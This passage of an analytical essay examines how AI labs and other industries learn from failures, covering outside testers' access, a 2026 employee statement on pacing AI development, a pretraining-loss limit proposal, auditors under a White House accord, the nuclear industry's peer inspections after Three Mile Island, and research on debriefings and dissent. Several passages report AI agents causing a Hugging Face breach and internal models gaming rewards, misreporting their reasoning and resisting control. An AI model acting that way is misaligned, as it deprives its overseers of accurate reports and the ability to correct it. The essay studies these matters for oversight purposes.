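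Labs can give outside investigators more time after an accident. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach. These investigations can correct a lab's account of what went wrong, but they come too late to affect the release of the models involved.

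Labs choose whether to allow outside testing before a release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side." Testers thus have a reason to soften criticism, much as the managers of Product X softened their memos. In August, five US senators cited the breach in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) and asked the Trump administration whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking and under what legal authority.

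Some labs may still underestimate the dangers of testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. When he raised the problem with a leading AI company, it suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet, although OpenAI's models had just shown how that could go wrong.

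Longer testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that led it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model can do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, outsiders need access while a model is still being trained, and labs have even less reason to grant it then.

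## AI lab employees who question the pace of development

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, over a thousand AI lab employees publicly questioned the pace of development by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement is the strongest evidence against the claim that constant testing keeps employees from doubting their lab's goals. If that claim were true, few employees would have signed, especially since they have even more to lose by criticizing a lab than outside testers, who need its goodwill.

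### The request

The signers wrote that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They said society might need time to respond, but that competition strongly discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

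The signers did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a third party to check that every company was slowing down.

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the statement had 1,324 signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) cites an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares don't show how common doubt is, since people who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or found the statement too weak.

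Some signers questioned the assumptions behind their own work. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind who signed as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Labs assume it will when they treat a good score as evidence that a model is safe. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wishes they were harder to find.

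Employees seem to speak more openly than they once did. In 2024, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former lab employees, six of them anonymous, who said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. When the statement "Pacing the Frontier" came out, 267 of its 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). But unlike the 2024 letter, the statement didn't criticize the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees need less courage to sign something their boss has already approved, so the statement is weaker evidence that they can question a goal their managers still defend.

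### Skeptics

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the statement progress but thought it understated the danger. He suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make readers think of models breaking out of tests, while many signers meant AI replacing humanity. Soares would have asked for an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop".

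A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised a different objection, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, but that this one tried to change the policy of a US government unwilling to give international bodies control over a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because they make it easier for officials to justify acting.

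Others distrust the companies' motives. Amodei followed the statement with an essay in September. Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but saw this as a reason not to let the industry police itself. An insincere company could also endorse the statement to appear responsible without giving anything up until governments acted.

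### Individual insight and organizational learning

Argyris and Schön held that an organization learns only when its members' insights enter the rules and practices they share. If an engineer decides that a safety test is worthless, the lab has learned nothing until, for example, its managers stop accepting that test as a reason to launch. By this standard, the more than 1,300 signatures show only that individuals are questioning the pace. Even the companies' endorsements mainly changed what the companies say they believe, which Argyris and Schön called espoused theories. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day speed up model development so much that the world would need to control the pace, while Anthropic said its own research had shown the need for tools to do this.

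Both companies paused some training that summer. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the statement, but Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause. An OpenAI employee who signed the statement and uses the pseudonym Roon called the pauses a possible success for it, then suggested acting "proactively" next time, before a loss of control.

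At Anthropic, it is easier to see how a change of mind led to a change of conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from extra time. He also thought the matter was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a swarm of agents could behave.

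Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the evaluators had started work by November. The company then delayed training its next model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff it moved to safety work came from the teams that make models more capable.

Amodei examined and rejected the assumption that slowing down would achieve little. Anthropic then changed its conduct, so this looks like double-loop learning by the organization. But a chief executive can turn a change of mind into company policy far more easily than an engineer can. Amodei also did not cite his employees' signatures as a reason, so the case doesn't show that their doubts change decisions.

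### Doubts about unreleased models

Four months after the statement, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the stronger models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

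The tests seem to have encouraged these doubts. Researchers saw models gaming their rewards and writing misleading accounts of their reasoning, and some of the researchers concluded that current safety methods would not last. One told Mills that models smarter than their developers could trick them, and that many existing methods would then "go out the window."

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would change who can use a model but not the goal of building a stronger one. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

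Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. At the company that made Product X, top managers didn't understand how bad things were because their staff had played down the problems. Mills reports that staff at these labs were debating the danger among themselves but didn't trust executives to act on it. The report can't show how many employees share this view, since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

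### Competition as an explanation

Engineers, chief scientists and a chief executive can all question the pace of development while their companies keep building, so silence can't be the main obstacle to slowing down. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

Suppose two labs would each get a benefit of 3 if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 4 and the other 0. Each lab gets 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 each, even if everyone at both labs understands that they could have had 3. They can't easily agree privately to slow down because, as Amodei notes, some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

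However, the labs themselves help create this pressure. Amodei argues that a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that Anthropic makes its rivals race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. A lab that cites competition as a reason to keep building should therefore also question its goal of staying ahead.

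Under the competition explanation, a lab would soon slow down if its rivals verifiably did, even without a new test result, and would speed up again if a rival did. If reliance on measurement keeps a lab from questioning its goals, the lab might also slow down, but it would spend the extra time running more tests of the same kind and treat good scores as enough reason to resume. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would therefore have to look beyond the slowdown itself, at whether the lab used the time to reconsider what its tests can show and whether it should build the next model at all.

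The industry has not yet had a coordinated slowdown that could settle this. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 came close together, but each company had its own incidents to deal with, so the pauses are a poor substitute for a coordinated one.

Anthropic has also slowed down alone. In April, Bau (2026) praised it for pausing over a danger it had found, despite "cutthroat competition" with OpenAI, and expected Wall Street and national security officials to press it to resume. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called November's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's willingness to move first suggests that competition does not fully determine what labs do. But a company that is ahead can delay briefly without losing its lead,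 so competition may still limit how long a delay lasts.

Competition probably explains why labs keep building despite open doubts, but it explains much less well why testers overlook faults in their own routines. The UK AI Security Institute overlooked such faults even though it has no rivals.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

To slow down together, labs would need some way to compare their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers also express this as perplexity, and loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

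Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they could help competitors. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of roughly 2. He admitted that he didn't know what these abilities would be and that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wanted developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

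Responding on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal but identified three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve, though only a month earlier the company had removed much of the evidence from METR's public assessment to avoid helping other developers.

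A limit on loss doesn't account for what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

Companies could also cheat by making their loss look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its developer could stay within the limit. This is Goodhart's law in reverse, since labs would benefit from a bad score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider a loss limit worthwhile, but think other ways of pacing development are better.

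Kaplan still worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Even honestly reported figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models are equally uncertain about a word, each with a total loss of 2, the one that treats the word as one token has a loss of 2 per token. The one that splits it into two tokens averages 1 per token, so it would wrongly seem closer to the limit.

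Kaplan therefore also wants labs to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Labs usually treat a better evaluation score as a reason to continue, but under Pachocki's proposal they would treat it as a reason to stop and ask whether developers understand what they have built. Measurement can therefore help a lab question its goals if the lab decides beforehand which result would make it stop. By Argyris and Schön's standard, though, the proposal remains the insight of a few senior scientists until a lab adopts a limit and holds back a training run because of it.

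## The US nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Employees at AI labs have asked governments to help them slow down together. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear power plants began pressing one another to be safer without waiting for a law. They gave up an assumption about safety and set up an organization to inspect every plant, and their safety record improved. Yet in 2002, one of those plants came close to a serious accident that neither the industry nor its regulator had foreseen.

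### The Kemeny Commission

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room indicated only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but well over 100,000 people left the area.

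President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's report (1979) concluded that people had contributed more to the accident than equipment had. After years in which no plant had harmed the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction. The industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had concentrated on equipment and on complying with a mass of regulations. They had prepared mainly for the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which requires automatic systems to react within seconds. A small leak develops slowly, so the outcome depends much more on the operators.

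Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reports that the commission found the operators' training met the NRC's standards but called those standards "shallow". A plant could therefore meet the training standards and still have unprepared operators.

The industry had also ignored a warning. In September 1977, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote a blunt memo urging it to give operators clear instructions, because the same mistake could be very serious elsewhere. The company issued none.

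The commission wanted the industry to assume that nuclear power is dangerous by nature, and to keep asking whether its safeguards were sufficient. It also said the industry should set and police its own standards, since following regulations doesn't guarantee safety. It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had just created, might do this.

### Peer inspection

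The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979. The utilities that own the plants pay for it and oversee it. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step because the utilities also gave INPO ample authority to press them for change. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon accident, INPO covered 26 utilities and 66 sites on a 24-month cycle, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

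In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place explains that an inspection starts with data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly power output. A team of inspectors then spends about two weeks at the plant. Some work for INPO, and others are operators and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and see how operators handle emergencies in a simulator. If what they see falls far enough short of INPO's standards, they write it up as an area for improvement, and the plant has to correct it.

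INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO's early years, describes a closed yearly meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had done. Executives with poor ratings were embarrassed in front of the people whose respect mattered most to them.

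Argyris thought that people hide errors to avoid embarrassment, and INPO used the same fear to get executives to correct them. This worked partly because errors were harder to hide from inspectors who ran similar plants themselves. INPO's rating also gave executives a better summary than BP's injury rate did, because it came from people who had spent two weeks watching the work.

The ratings also affected utilities financially through insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the utilities, that uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

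Devanney also thinks shared liability is the reason INPO exists. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one plant has an accident that costs more than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the others have to pay what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. But in 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was little compared with the value of a plant. The utilities probably had more to fear from the public and the regulator. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had other reactors from the same supplier shut down for changes, whoever owned them. Rees's title refers to this dependence on one another.

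Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on a regulator's power to close a plant.

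### Performance before and after

US nuclear plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. No US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

The output figures mainly measure reliability. A well-maintained plant breaks down less, but a plant can also produce more by putting off an inspection. The lack of meltdowns is more direct evidence of safety, although meltdowns are rare. US reactors have run for a combined total of more than 4,000 years since 1979. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of melting down in a year, the chance of no meltdown in 4,000 years of operation would be about 2%, so the real risk is probably lower than 1 in 1,000. But if the risk were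 1 in 4,000, the chance of no meltdown would be 37%, and a country with 95 reactors could still expect one about every 42 years.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO. The NRC issued many new requirements after the accident, including better control rooms, more training, new emergency procedures and a technical adviser on every shift. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. The timing also suggests other causes. Output rose by 10 percentage points in the 1980s, when INPO was new, and by 22 in the 1990s, when states began to open their electricity markets to competition and owners closed some weak plants.

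World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders credited self-regulation when they testified in August 2010, but they were judging their own work. Rees also relied heavily on people in the industry, so his study is better evidence of how INPO influenced executives than of how much safer it made their plants.

The industry's answers to the three questions are still clearer than BP's. It took an accident to make the utilities examine the assumption that a plant is safe if it follows the regulations. They then rejected that assumption and began sending inspectors to watch how people worked, which was double-loop learning.

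### Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers making repairs at Davis-Besse found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel, the NRC announced later that year. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid to help control the reactor. The NRC explains that water had seeped out through cracks and evaporated, leaving behind acid that ate into the steel. In one place, only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, as at Three Mile Island.

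The industry knew that boric acid could corrode a reactor vessel. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry concluded that serious corrosion was unlikely, because plants would detect a leak before it did much damage. The NRC agreed. Peer inspectors are good at noticing when one plant does worse than the rest, but not at noticing a mistake that all the plants share. This assumption was very hard for them to question because their own plants relied on it too.

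As at BP, good ratings made matters worse by reassuring people who already had evidence of the danger. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so the public can't easily check what it had told the plant's owner. The NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer, according to *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. In 2000, the NRC's inspector at the site had received a photograph of rust and boric acid on the vessel.

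An NRC task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable. Its reasons, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, were that the owner had not given safety problems enough attention and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on what had happened at other plants. The NRC had chosen staff who had never overseen Davis-Besse, so they had no earlier judgments of their own to defend. They made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

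The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) told utilities to cultivate a questioning attitude. The Kemeny Commission had asked for much the same thing 25 years earlier. The industry had revised one assumption after Three Mile Island but still became too confident in another.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor that also checks them,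 and a board committee that receives the results.

The companies set dates on December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

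An auditor who starts before the standards exist could help the company write better ones. But if the auditor only checks whether the company follows its own standards, that would be single-loop learning, because the standards themselves would go unquestioned. The company could pass and still be unprepared, as the operators at Three Mile Island were. INPO's inspectors knew other plants, so they could tell managers when a practice the managers took for granted was poor. An auditor who had worked for several AI labs might be able to do the same. Anthropic has already had METR review one of its risk reports.

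The internal teams' effectiveness will depend on their authority. The US Navy, where several of INPO's early leaders had served, tightened its submarine safety rules after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, Navy managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a third group enforces the safety rules. A lab could copy this by letting its product managers release only models that the internal team had approved. A team that can only report its findings to its superiors has much less power.

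### Whether the nuclear industry's conditions apply to AI labs

The US nuclear industry changed after the accident at Three Mile Island, which the whole country saw. Former senator Bob Graham, who helped lead the oil spill commission, pointed out that the nuclear and chemical industries each formed their safety organizations after a disaster (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). AI labs have now had visible accidents too, and Mascellino connects the accord's language about hacking with the labs' disclosures of such incidents. But Three Mile Island kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for decades. The breach of Hugging Face has had no such effect on AI, so labs have less reason than nuclear companies did to fear a rival's mistakes.

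Labs also share much less liability. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of every AI developer. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to emerge without government intervention. It would give labs a reason to inspect one another, but competition would still discourage this. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so one could show its problems to another without losing customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn very valuable secrets. Professional auditors are therefore more practical for labs than peer inspectors, although they may know less about the work.

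Regulation of the AI labs is weak. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) notes that the consequences of breaking it are unclear. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The government's AI task force has been firmer about incidents. It told labs to report them and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Still, the accord gives nobody the power that the NRC used at Peach Bottom.

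*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI, rates self-regulation without independent certification as the weakest, but says that independent auditors or accredited laboratories could strengthen an industry arrangement. Their value depends largely on who sets their standards. The signers of the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The American Petroleum Institute, which published the oil industry's safety indicators after Texas City, is also that industry's main lobbyist, whereas INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organization. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could meet.

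AI also changes much faster than reactors. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so inspectors can return every two years and find largely the same machine. On that schedule, inspectors who visited OpenAI in July 2025, just before it released GPT-5, would not have been due back until well after the release of GPT-6 Astra. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety rules, although they recognize that AI's inner workings are harder to understand.

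INPO's inspectors spend much of their time watching how people work, and a lab's working habits may last longer than its models. An inspector could ask who receives an alert, who else hears about it and who can stop a test. The answers could have revealed the gaps that let OpenAI miss warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

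## Debriefings, incident reports and assigned dissent

The nuclear industry relied on inspectors from other plants to notice what a plant's own staff had stopped questioning. Other organizations have tried to get their own staff to do this, by reviewing each job together, reporting mistakes or appointing someone to argue against a plan. There is good evidence that some of these practices improve people's work, but much less that they lead people to question their goals.

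### Debriefings in a fighter squadron

A debriefing, or after-action review, is a meeting in which people discuss what they have just done and decide what to do differently. According to *Enhancing your practice*, the US Army developed its version in the 1970s. Until then, senior officers had lectured soldiers on their mistakes, which seemed to make units perform worse. In the new reviews, the leader asked open questions and the soldiers criticized their own performance.

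*How Organizations Learn* (Ron, Lipshitz and Popper, 2006) describes demanding debriefings in an Israeli F-16 squadron. After each flight, the crews who had flown together spent 45 minutes watching cockpit video and looking for errors. The formation's leader ran the meeting, even if others outranked them. At the end of the day, the whole squadron met for another hour. These reviews took up 40–50% of flying days.

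Pilots had to point out their own errors, explain them and say what they should have done. A deputy commander said he put useful comments directly into the standard procedures, so the lessons could reach the whole squadron. By Argyris and Schön's standard, this was organizational learning.

Pilots also learned to "fly the post-flight review", meaning to fly in a way that would look good to their colleagues afterwards. Ron and colleagues think this encouraged better flying. It probably did where the video captured what mattered, but, as Goodhart's law predicts, pilots could also neglect what the video didn't show.

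The interviewees summed up the reviews in three questions: what happened, what went wrong, and how to do better next time. People who answer these questions will usually learn to carry out a mission better without asking whether it made sense. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with 13 pilots and navigators, whom the researchers selected in consultation with the squadron's commander, so it may reflect how the squadron liked to see its reviews.

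### Debriefings in operating rooms

In *Briefing-debriefing* (2007), Vashdi, Bamberger and colleagues adapted the Air Force's method for the surgical departments of a large Israeli hospital. They hoped to promote double-loop learning by having staff speak openly whatever their status and look for causes in the hospital's systems as well as in individual mistakes.

Caceres Auqui and Furlan report that staff mostly achieved single-loop learning. One main barrier was that teams had to tell executives what they had learned only if the procedure required it or someone senior asked. Suppose a surgical team finds that it keeps running late because the hospital schedules too many operations. The team can prepare its instruments earlier, but only executives can reconsider how many operations the hospital should aim for. If executives never hear about the problem, the team will keep finding ways to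 work faster.

Vashdi, Bamberger and Erez (2013), in *Can Surgical Teams Ever Learn?*, tested the effect on performance. They took three groups of three similar wards and randomly chose one ward in each group for training. Before an operation, the trained teams were supposed to discuss the procedure, the equipment and possible complications. Afterwards, they were supposed to discuss what had happened, whether they had met their goals, what had stopped them and what to change.

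Medical students who didn't know which wards had received the training observed 250 operations. Teams from the trained wards performed 135 of them, but only 59 of those teams held both meetings, and 55 held neither. Staff mostly said they were short of time or couldn't get everyone together.

Teams whose members had debriefed more often and more regularly finished operations faster. In simple operations, they also had fewer adverse events, such as complications. The researchers randomly assigned the training, but teams decided for themselves whether to debrief. Well-organized staff may have been better at both debriefing and operating. The study also measured only how well the teams operated, so it can't show whether anyone changed an assumption.

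### What the meta-analyses measured

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, combined the results of 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 individuals or teams. Debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores without debriefing averaged 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 10, scores with it would average 106.7.

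Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement. It is equivalent to moving from the middle of the undebriefed group to above about 75% of it, and doesn't mean that people did 25% more work or made 25% fewer errors. The effect was still 0.54 after they removed three studies with unusually large results, which is impressive for meetings that averaged about 18 minutes.

Most of the evidence came from simulations, but the effect was similar, at 0.56, in the six samples from real work. The effect was much larger with subjective ratings (1.07) than with objective measures (0.58). People may rate a team more highly partly because they know it has debriefed, so 0.58 is probably the better guide.

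Keiser and Arthur's later meta-analysis (2021) found an overall effect of 0.79. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists attitudes such as confidence among the outcomes, along with knowledge, teamwork and task performance. Most of the rigorous studies took place in training.

The two meta-analyses differ on who should lead a debriefing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams working on their joint performance did better when they led their own reviews. An organization therefore can't assume that hiring a facilitator will help.

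Neither analysis shows whether people questioned their goals. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli deliberately counted only performance, and a confident, well-coordinated team may be pursuing the wrong target. The usual debriefing questions encourage teams to leave the target unquestioned. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* lists four, in which participants start with what was supposed to happen and then explain why the result differed. They can answer all four without asking whether the plan was any good.

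*Debriefing with good judgment* (2007) describes a debriefing method that helps medical trainees bring out and resolve dilemmas raised by a simulation. Its developers say the method often leads trainees to reflect and change their behavior, but they base this on their own experience of about 2,000 debriefings.

In *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, Brennan and Abimbola (2024) looked for double-loop learning by comparing three pairs of disease outbreak reviews, each pair covering one disease in one country. They found single-loop learning, or improvement in pursuit of the same goal, in all the reviews, often as part of double-loop learning. In Nigeria, for example, a review of a Lassa fever outbreak recommended treatment centers with trained teams, and the following year's review found that such teams had reduced health workers' exposure to the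 disease.

How much officials learned depended on who took part, how closely they focused on specific issues, how long they had to follow up, and how much pressure the health system was under. However, Brennan and Abimbola define double-loop learning broadly enough to include cases where officials tackled the same problem in a different way. They also relied mainly on governments' own reports, which are weak evidence of what officials believed.

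### Incident reports

Incident-reporting systems collect reports of errors and near misses from across an organization so that others can learn from them. Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on whether these systems make hospitals safer. Caceres Auqui and Furlan report that the evidence in 33 of the 35 papers was of single-loop learning, such as direct improvements to clinical settings. There was no strong evidence that reporting changed a hospital's culture or how people thought.

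An incident report usually covers one event, which makes a narrow fix attractive. If a nurse confuses two drugs with similar labels, the pharmacy can store them further apart. This is worth doing, but the hospital may still assume that careful staff will always notice the difference between labels. Someone would have to compare reports from many wards to see that this assumption is wrong, and would need the authority to change how the hospital buys and labels drugs to act on that finding.

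Staff who get no feedback, like many of the nurses in Mazur and colleagues' study, may report only what they have to. The organization then loses the evidence it needs to spot a pattern.

The 33 papers don't rule out that reporting sometimes leads to deeper changes. A researcher who counts medication errors before and after a new procedure can tell whether it reduced errors, but not whether managers now think differently about safety.

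### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against a plan, whatever they think of it. Appointing one seems a promising way around defensive routines, since nobody can blame the critic for doing the job.

Schwenk's (1990) meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better decisions when they received a critique along with expert advice than when they received the advice alone. He found no clear advantage over advice alone for dialectical inquiry, in which people compare a plan with a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In these experiments, better decisions meant better performance on the task, which participants could achieve without giving up a goal.

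Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) came closer to measuring whether groups question their assumptions. In a laboratory experiment, they had groups work on a business problem and judged both their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Groups that used a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry did better on both than groups that sought consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. An organization could therefore stop using an assigned critic because people dislike the practice, even if it improves their thinking.

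The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas the middle managers behind Product X were defending their own work. An experiment with a business case can't show how well a devil's advocate would do against managers in that position.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues had groups discuss a problem with someone who either sincerely held a minority view or had been assigned to argue for it. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions, while assigned dissent tended to make them think of further reasons for the view they already held.

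If people know a critic is playing a role, they can answer the arguments without wondering why a sensible colleague disagrees. They may then become more confident in the plan because they feel they have considered the objections. Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one.

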